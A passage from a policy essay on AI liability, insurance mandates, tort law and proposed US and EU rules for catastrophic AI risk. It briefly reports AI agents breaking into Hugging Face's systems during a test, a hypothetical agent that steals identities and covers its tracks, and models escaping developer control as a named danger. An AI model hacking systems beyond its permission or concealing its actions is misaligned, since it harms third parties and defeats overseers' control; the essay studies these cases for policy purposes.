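| Narrow mandate with a specialised insurer | Developers, through regular premiums | About $2 billion, or more if the law requires it | The insurer can learn from inspections and small claims | Helps only if the insurer already exists and can keep up with new systems |
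| Layers like those for nuclear power | The developer's insurer, then all developers after an accident | About $16 billion for nuclear power, perhaps tens of billions for AI | Pays for medium-sized accidents | The first accident may cost far more than the fund holds |
| Fixed requirement of $10 billion to $100 billion | Developers, through premiums or reserves | $100 billion | Makes smaller developers more careful or keeps them out | Hardly restrains the richest developers if they can use their own money |
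| Cover that grows with capabilities | Developers, before training or release | Whatever insurers can provide | Insurers can improve their tests as systems advance | Can block a dangerous system if tests reveal the danger |
| Shared residual liability | Rivals, after the responsible developer runs out of money | Perhaps $2.3 trillion to $9.2 trillion | Rivals can respond to each other's accidents | Rivals must find the danger before any accident |
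| Government fee | Developers, before each training run | No limit on the harm that the fee can reflect | Experts can use evidence from accidents | Can work without any accident if the fee is already in force |

A fast takeoff would make a yearly survey unreliable, because Trout's proposal would fix the scale of fees until the next survey. At the pace of 2026, developers could release two generations of models between surveys. More frequent surveys would help, but experts might still know little about unreleased systems.

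### Insurers are withdrawing from AI

Most of these designs need insurers, and in 2026 many insurers were trying to avoid covering AI risks. Allen reports that more than 60 American insurance providers had applied to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of those requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed excluding any claim that involved "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could lose cover for a claim because the plaintiff alleged that AI was used, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

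Specialist insurers sell AI policies, but they cap payouts at $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. The company would need more than six times as much to satisfy even the narrow $2 billion mandate.

The insurance industry's Geneva Association tested generative AI against nine standard conditions for insuring a risk, and found that it clearly failed three. Allen explains the failures as follows:

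- **The largest possible loss is too big.** Insurers rely on most customers not having an accident at the same time. If thousands of businesses use the same AI model, one fault could produce claims from all of them.
- **The average loss is unknown.** Past cases range from 812 Canadian dollars, over bad advice from an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.
- **Customers know much more than insurers.** Insurers usually can't check how a business uses AI, so they can't tell careful customers from careless ones.

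Those failures affect the deterrence designs differently. An insurer that covered only a handful of developers could study each of them closely, which would lessen the third. It would have more trouble with the first, because so few customers can't spread the cost of a catastrophe. The exclusions mainly show how insurers treat ordinary businesses that use AI, not what insurers would do if a law guaranteed them customers and limited their losses.

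Some insurance experts expect the problem to be temporary. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that the concerns will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. Many existing policies cover AI harms without mentioning them. Insurers have also begun to offer dedicated AI cover, as they did for cyberattacks, and cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI policies with payouts in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

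Insurance that covers AI risks without mentioning them does little for deterrence, because an insurer can't charge for a risk it hasn't noticed. According to the industry report, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was of this unmentioned kind. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, describes the report's scenario of a severe AI event with about $100 billion in direct losses. Cover in the billions would pay for only a few per cent of that.

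The comparison with cyber insurance is also less encouraging if takeoff is fast. Allen notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to become an ordinary product, and that insurers learned to price it only after a series of large data breaches. Allen wants the government to collect reports of AI incidents and license independent bodies to inspect AI systems, which would give insurers some of the missing information sooner. Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed inspectors, funded Allen's report.

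### The record of cyber insurance

Even a mature insurance market may not make its customers safer. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied cyber insurance in 2025 for lessons about AI and, according to Allen's summary, concluded that it had largely failed as a form of regulation. Insurers competed by cutting prices and expanding coverage rather than by improving security. They asked customers for few precautions and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance the criminals.

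Trout replies that insurers have at least estimated the total risk well. In 2017, the year of the NotPetya attack, American cyber insurers paid claims equal to about 32% of their premiums. Their losses rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic moved work online, but then returned to normal. This is good evidence that cyber insurance is profitable, but much weaker evidence that insurers can deter catastrophes, because many policies exclude the worst attacks or limit what they pay for them. Merck's $1.4 billion claim, for example, was on its property insurance.

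Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism applies most strongly to a broad mandate with many competing insurers. A single insurer would not have to cut prices to keep its customers, and the narrow mandate would give it only a few companies to inspect. Trout accepts that the insurer might still struggle to compare one developer's technology with another's. It could instead base premiums on simpler facts, such as how widely a company deployed its systems. That would discourage developers from deploying too much too soon, but would not reward them for making each system safer. The insurer could also require specific precautions, as cyber insurers now do with multi-factor authentication.

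### How well insurers have priced other catastrophes

The best evidence that insurers can judge the risk of a rare catastrophe comes from nuclear power. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

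American Nuclear Insurers also observes and prices the risk at individual plants, as deterrence requires. Its nuclear engineers inspect each site, and it adjusts the premium according to what they find. Its ratings broadly agree with the federal regulator's reports and the industry's own safety index.

Nuclear insurers had advantages that AI insurers would lack. A reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, so an inspection remains useful for years. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, two years before the 1981 study, may also have influenced the premiums. And the policies capped insurers' losses, so their success doesn't show that they could price a loss of trillions of dollars.

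Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. The next year, Congress passed a law under which the government shares the largest losses.

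Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they know about, even with little data, but not one they have failed to imagine. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers did fairly well because they had planned for epidemics, while insurers that covered lost business income had not expected long lockdowns. A mandate that named specific AI catastrophes would at least force an insurer to think about them in advance, but it would not help with a catastrophe that nobody had named. Most terrorism insurers stayed in business after the 2001 attacks and so could correct their prices, but an AI catastrophe might not leave most insurers in business.

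## Checking current law and bills, and deciding when rules set in advance are needed

Damages for near misses and compulsory insurance can restrain developers only if lawmakers or courts adopt them. Five questions help to judge what a law or bill would do:

1. **What fault must the victim show?** If victims must prove carelessness or intent, a developer can cause harm and pay nothing.
2. **Who can sue?** A developer has no financial reason to prevent a harm if the people who suffer it have no claim.
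3. **Can damages exceed compensation?** If they can't, a developer that has a near miss pays only for the small harm, and nothing for the catastrophe it risked.
4. **Must the developer prove in advance that it can pay?** If not, a start-up with $1 billion can run a system that might cause a $20 billion loss.
5. **Does the rule displace stronger ones?** A weak federal law that overrides strict state laws can leave developers with less to fear than before.

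Rules on fault and the right to sue matter mostly for harms that a developer can afford, while extra damages and proof of ability to pay matter more for losses beyond its capital.

### Existing American tort law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. Those laws already apply to AI. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to anyone its activities foreseeably endanger. If researchers asked a model to write a computer worm during a test, and the worm escaped and damaged millions of machines, the machines' owners could sue for negligence without any new statute.

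Plaintiffs could prove negligence more easily if they had safety rules to cite. Courts treat a breach of a safety statute as strong, sometimes conclusive, evidence of negligence, and they also give weight to industry standards. An administration that relies on lawsuits while rejecting new safety rules therefore leaves plaintiffs with less evidence.

The law is less settled when someone misuses a model, for example to attack a bank. Courts generally don't hold a company liable for misuse it couldn't have foreseen. AI developers have publicly warned about misuse, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect that states could divide over AI in the same way. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they think "enormous" or "indeterminate"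 liability would be unfair. After a catastrophe, a court might therefore award less than the developer could pay.

Product liability could help some victims, but most courts have not treated software as a product unless it is part of a physical one. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier Senate bill, would make developers liable for defective design and failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

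Sometimes an AI system causes harm and nobody is liable. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user was careful and couldn't have foreseen this, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, S 358, that would make the developer pay in such cases. Victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it.

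An article described in The ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's blog, proposes a smaller change than the Rhode Island bill. A victim of such conduct could take a negligence case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful, which would not matter under the Rhode Island bill.

### The Senate proposal on rogue agents

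The main federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like a confession if they described employees instead of AI agents. But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that prosecutors must prove a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not rely on current law to bring a charge.

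Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI, thinks companies will find it harder to plead ignorance after each incident, because they now know what their agents can do. That argument seems stronger for negligence than for hacking, because a developer may know that its agents sometimes break into other systems without knowing that a particular agent is about to do so.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as already introduced. The bill has not become law.

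The bill would amend the hacking law to cover operators and developers of AI agents, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Both could face civil claims and criminal charges, and both the federal government and state attorneys general could bring cases.

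Two days earlier, Hawley had described a different test, under which developers would be liable for reckless design, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. A developer that made an ordinary mistake in isolating a test would probably not have been reckless, but it might have failed to use reasonable safeguards. The test in the announced bill is closer to negligence. To let victims sue on that basis, Congress would also have to change a sentence in the hacking law that rules out civil claims over negligently designed software.

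Murphy said that executives could go to prison. This threat doesn't depend on how much money the company has, and a judge could impose a longer sentence for a larger loss. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the executives knew, and no court would exist to try them after human extinction. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply if a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

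### Drafts that would make developers easier to sue

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a way for people harmed by AI to win damages. Neither article mentions damages beyond compensation or a requirement to carry insurance.

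Making lawsuits easier to win matters most for harms a developer can pay for. In an earlier example, raising victims' chance of winning in court from 25% to 80% made a $30 million safeguard worth buying. The same increase would do very little to make activity B safer, which has a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected liability of a developer with $100 billion would rise from $2.5 million a year to $8 million. The $50 million precaution that halves the risk would save $4 million a year, so the developer still wouldn't buy it.

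The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, combines liability with direct control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These powers could prevent a loss too large for anyone to pay, which liability alone could not. But most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, enough time for three generations of models if a new one arrives every six months.

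The SAFE AI Act would leave stronger state laws in place. But a separate draft that Senate negotiators were discussing in September would override state AI laws, while creating a duty of care for AI companies and letting Washington block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. If Rhode Island had already passed its bill, the victims of the identity-stealing agent could once again have to prove carelessness under such an override. How much legal protection they lost would depend on whether the override reached ordinary tort law or only statutes about AI.

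### The European Union's product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Victims must prove that a product was defective and harmed them, but not that its maker was careless. If the technology makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when the evidence suggests it is likely.

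Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Hugging Face could not have used it because it is a company. The directive does not provide for punitive damages or require developers to buy insurance. It also stops member states from adopting stricter product liability rules on the matters it covers, although victims can still sue under national negligence law.

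The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped people suing under national negligence law to obtain evidence, and would have let courts presume causation in some cases. It might have helped victims win more cases, but it would not have increased what a developer could pay.

### How the rules treat losses beyond a developer's capital

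| Rule | Fault required | Who can sue | Penalties beyond compensation | Proof that the developer can pay | Effect on stronger rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American tort law | Usually carelessness | Mainly people with injuries or damaged property | Punitive damages, usually for malice or recklessness | None | Leaves them in place |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | For developers, a lack of reasonable safeguards | Hacking victims and public prosecutors | Criminal penalties | None reported | Not reported |
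| CLAIM Act draft | Not reported | Third parties harmed by AI | None reported | None reported | Not reported |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Covers unintended actions by models | Third parties harmed by AI | None reported | None reported | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| EU Product Liability Directive | None, but the product must be defective | Individuals | None | None | Blocks stricter national product rules |

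Constitutional limits would make it hard for American courts to use punitive damages against a catastrophic risk. Among the bills, only the AI Agent Accountability Act's prison terms and the SAFE AI Act's power to block models would do much to restrain a developer once the possible loss far exceeds its capital.

### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Before publishing his 1986 model of judgment-proof injurers, Shavell compared lawsuits with rules set in advance. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) names four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims will sue, and how much each system costs to run.

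**Knowledge** favours liability when companies understand their risks better than officials do. Officials who know less may require a useless precaution or forbid a harmless activity. In a slow takeoff, officials can learn from incidents and correct their rules, but developers will usually still know more, which favours liability for everyday harms. In a fast takeoff, the knowledge gap widens because the most advanced systems may exist only inside the companies. But a developer's expertise protects the public only if the developer has a reason to use it. That expertise can also be incomplete, as when Anthropic's checks failed to reveal how Mythos 5 might behave. Officials could narrow the gap by placing evaluators inside the companies, as the draft SAFE AI Act proposes.

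**Ability to pay** is a reason to prefer regulation to liability when a loss could exceed the developer's assets, because a rule can require a precaution whatever the developer's wealth. In a slow takeoff, liability can handle the early losses, but a rule is still needed for the later catastrophe. In a fast takeoff, a rule may be needed for the first loss.

A low **chance of a lawsuit** also favours regulation. Victims may not know who harmed them, or each may lose too little to sue. Both problems are likely in a slow takeoff, when thousands of businesses use the same few models. In a fast takeoff, victims might know which company was responsible but have no working court or no time to use one.

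**Administrative cost** usually favours liability, because courts spend money on a case only after someone is hurt, while regulators must check careful companies as well as careless ones. In a slow takeoff, inspecting every business that uses AI would be very expensive, but inspecting only the few companies that build the most advanced models would be much cheaper. That cost matters even less in a fast takeoff, given the possible losses, but the government must hire and train inspectors before it knows how fast progress will be.

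Activity B shows how these factors trade off. Suppose a rule made its developer take the $50 million precaution, and enforcement cost another $20 million a year. If the precaution worked, it would prevent $500 million of expected harm. The rule would be worth having even if officials were unsure they had chosen the right precaution, as long as it had more than a 14% chance of working. At 14%, the expected benefit would only equal the rule's $70 million cost.

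The same rule would add little for activity A, where the possible loss is $10 billion, because the developer already has the full incentive to prevent that loss and probably knows better than officials how to do so.

Shavell concludes that the best policy generally combines liability and regulation. Even a company that follows every rule should normally remain liable, since officials will have missed some dangers. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts usually treat obeying the rules as necessary, but not sufficient, to show reasonable care.

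### Whether tort law should fill gaps or come first

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. They want lawsuits to restrain developers until good regulation exists and to support that regulation afterwards. Courts can judge each case after the harm, without predicting how the technology will develop. Companies may also find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than a single agency.

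Their main reason for not relying on lawsuits is that a developer can't pay more than it has. They also think tort law develops too slowly, because a case can take years or even decades and most viable claims settle before judgment. Liability also does little to deter a developer that wrongly believes its system is safe, whereas a rule would bind that developer whatever it believed.

Negligence law may also discourage developers from looking for dangers, because their own research could become evidence against them. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require companies to investigate, or treat an investigation as evidence of care. The article in The ALI Adviser, however, describes the disincentive to investigate and disclose risks as a flaw that no change in tort doctrine would adequately cure.

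Weil replied in August 2024 that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance, with legislation passed in advance to authorise damages for near misses. Weil also thinks regulators are good at making companies follow established safety practices but poor at getting them to discover new ones. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so no rules could guarantee safety except a global ban on systems above a certain level of capability.

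The two sides also disagree about innovation. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage projects whose benefits go mostly to other people. If a system would earn its developer $1 billion, give the public another $3 billion in benefits and cause $2 billion of expected harm, society would gain overall, but a developer that had to pay for the harm would not build it. Weil would reward those benefits directly, through grants, prizes or tax credits, and still make the developer pay for the harm.

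Weil has a good reply to the complaint that juries can't estimate catastrophic risk. Regulators must also estimate it when they decide how strict to be, and they must do so before an accident has shown how a system fails. In 2025, Weil added that liability can work even if people disagree about the danger, whereas regulators need some agreement before they can write a rule.

A regulator may need much less agreement than this suggests. The $50 million precaution for activity B is worth requiring if the yearly chance of a $10 trillion loss is above one in 100,000. Experts who put that chance at one in 10,000 and experts who put it at one in 100 should therefore support the same rule, although their estimates of the damages for a near miss would differ a hundredfold. They would disagree about more expensive measures, such as delaying a release at a cost of $50 billion, which would be worthwhile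 only if it removed at least a one-in-200 chance of the catastrophe.

Weil accepts that liability works poorly if near misses are unlikely, and would add some direct rules, including cybersecurity requirements, government help to protect advanced models from foreign states, and perhaps rules on publishing model weights. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of takeoff to expect. Lawsuits can provide much of the deterrence if there are many near misses first whose damages developers can afford, and if legislatures authorise the extra damages. But van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger case for putting regulation first if the catastrophe may come before those near misses.

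They did not settle which kind of liability should accompany the rules. Ramakrishnan has since argued in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that negligence suits general-purpose AI models because it is flexible and takes more account of the benefits risky activities bring to others. Weil still prefers strict liability, partly because courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a highly technical field. An article in Lawfare describes a combined approach, in which officials would monitor dangerous AI products closely before sale and victims could sue afterwards.

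### Dean Ball's case against broad liability

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, fears that broad liability would do to software what it has done to other industries. Ball makes this argument in a series that began with the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025). In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball notes that COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches and mobile phone towers are all partly protected from lawsuits. Software companies have mostly protected themselves with contracts in which customers accept the product as it is.

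Ball doubts that a narrow liability law would stay narrow. Judges and juries created much of American strict product liability without legislation. A comment on Hyperdimensional, apparently by Ball, predicts that lawyers would stretch a law about catastrophes to cover many ordinary events as "critical harms". But Ball also expects courts to extend liability to AI if legislatures do nothing, and calls waiting the riskiest choice for the industry.

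One compromise would protect companies from lawsuits, fully or in part, if they met a regulator's standards. Another would protect companies that followed best practices set by the industry or a standards body. Companies could choose not to follow those practices, but they could then be sued as usual. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protection can weaken a company's incentive to do more than the standards require. This could be a serious problem for AI, because today's standards may soon be out of date.

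Ball's more ambitious idea is to replace most lawsuits with contracts that AI systems would negotiate. A developer might promise to cover millions of dollars of losses for a florist but offer less protection to a hospital, where mistakes are more dangerous. In return for using these contracts, the developer would be shielded from tort claims.

A reader objected that the central problem is harm to people who have no contract with the developer. Ball would let the contracts include compensation for bystanders, and legislators could set minimum terms. But bystanders would not take part in the negotiation, and both the developer and its customer would save money by promising them less. Hugging Face was such a bystander, because it had never agreed to let OpenAI's agents into its systems.

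A complete shield would also remove liability where it works best. If its contracts imposed no equivalent duty, the developer in activity A would lose its strong reason to prevent a $10 billion loss. The shield would make little difference in activity B, where the developer already has little reason to prevent the loss.

Ball does not expect contracts to handle catastrophes, and thinks liability only weakly encourages companies to prevent them because managers tend to put such extreme costs out of their minds. For these risks, Ball suggests narrow technical standards or, once people understand the risks better, a collective insurance scheme like the one for nuclear power. Ball wants much less liability than van der Merwe and colleagues do, but they all see a case for setting some standards before a catastrophe.

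### Anthropic's proposed block on dangerous models

A rule that applies before any harm needs a way to decide which systems are dangerous enough to stop. Anthropic proposed a test based on the size of the possible loss in a confidential draft bill that Politico obtained. Under the bill's main provision, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model that might cause at least $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

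The process would have several steps:

1. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the developer and its most advanced models. The developer could pay them, as long as this did not affect their independence.
2. An evaluator that found such a danger would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.
3. The department would present the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release.

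This approach does not depend on a developer's capital, because the government would act before anyone owed damages. The richest developers could pay far more than the $1 billion threshold. Anthropic had roughly $250 billion in cash after its share sales, so if its model threatened a loss between those two figures, the government could block the model, and Anthropic could pay if the harm occurred anyway. Smaller developers would leave a gap. If a start-up could pay only $100 million and its model threatened $900 million of damage, most of the loss would go unpaid, but the damage would be too small for the government to block the model on financial grounds. Requiring smaller developers to carry insurance up to the threshold would close that gap.

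An evaluator needs to consider the probability of a loss as well as its size. A very capable model could conceivably cause $1 billion of damage in an unlikely situation, so a low standard of proof might cover almost every advanced model. If a judge instead required the loss to be likely, the rule would miss activity B, whose catastrophe has only a one-in-10,000 chance each year. A clearer rule would set a maximum probability for each size of loss, although evaluators would often struggle to measure that probability.

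In a slow takeoff, evaluators could improve their tests after each incident, and a judge would have time to hear both sides. But if takeoff is fast, a model could become dangerous between two periodic evaluations. The 72-hour deadline starts only after an evaluator has finished, and the court would need more time to decide. Congress could shorten the delay by requiring the release to stop automatically until the judge rules.

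Stopping a release would also not prevent harm that a system causes before its release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The draft would bar any other part of the government from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, so officials might have no other way to stop a similar test. A developer that uses AI to speed up its own research could run its most dangerous systems internally for months without asking to release them. The rule would have to apply before training or internal use to restrain that developer in a fast takeoff.
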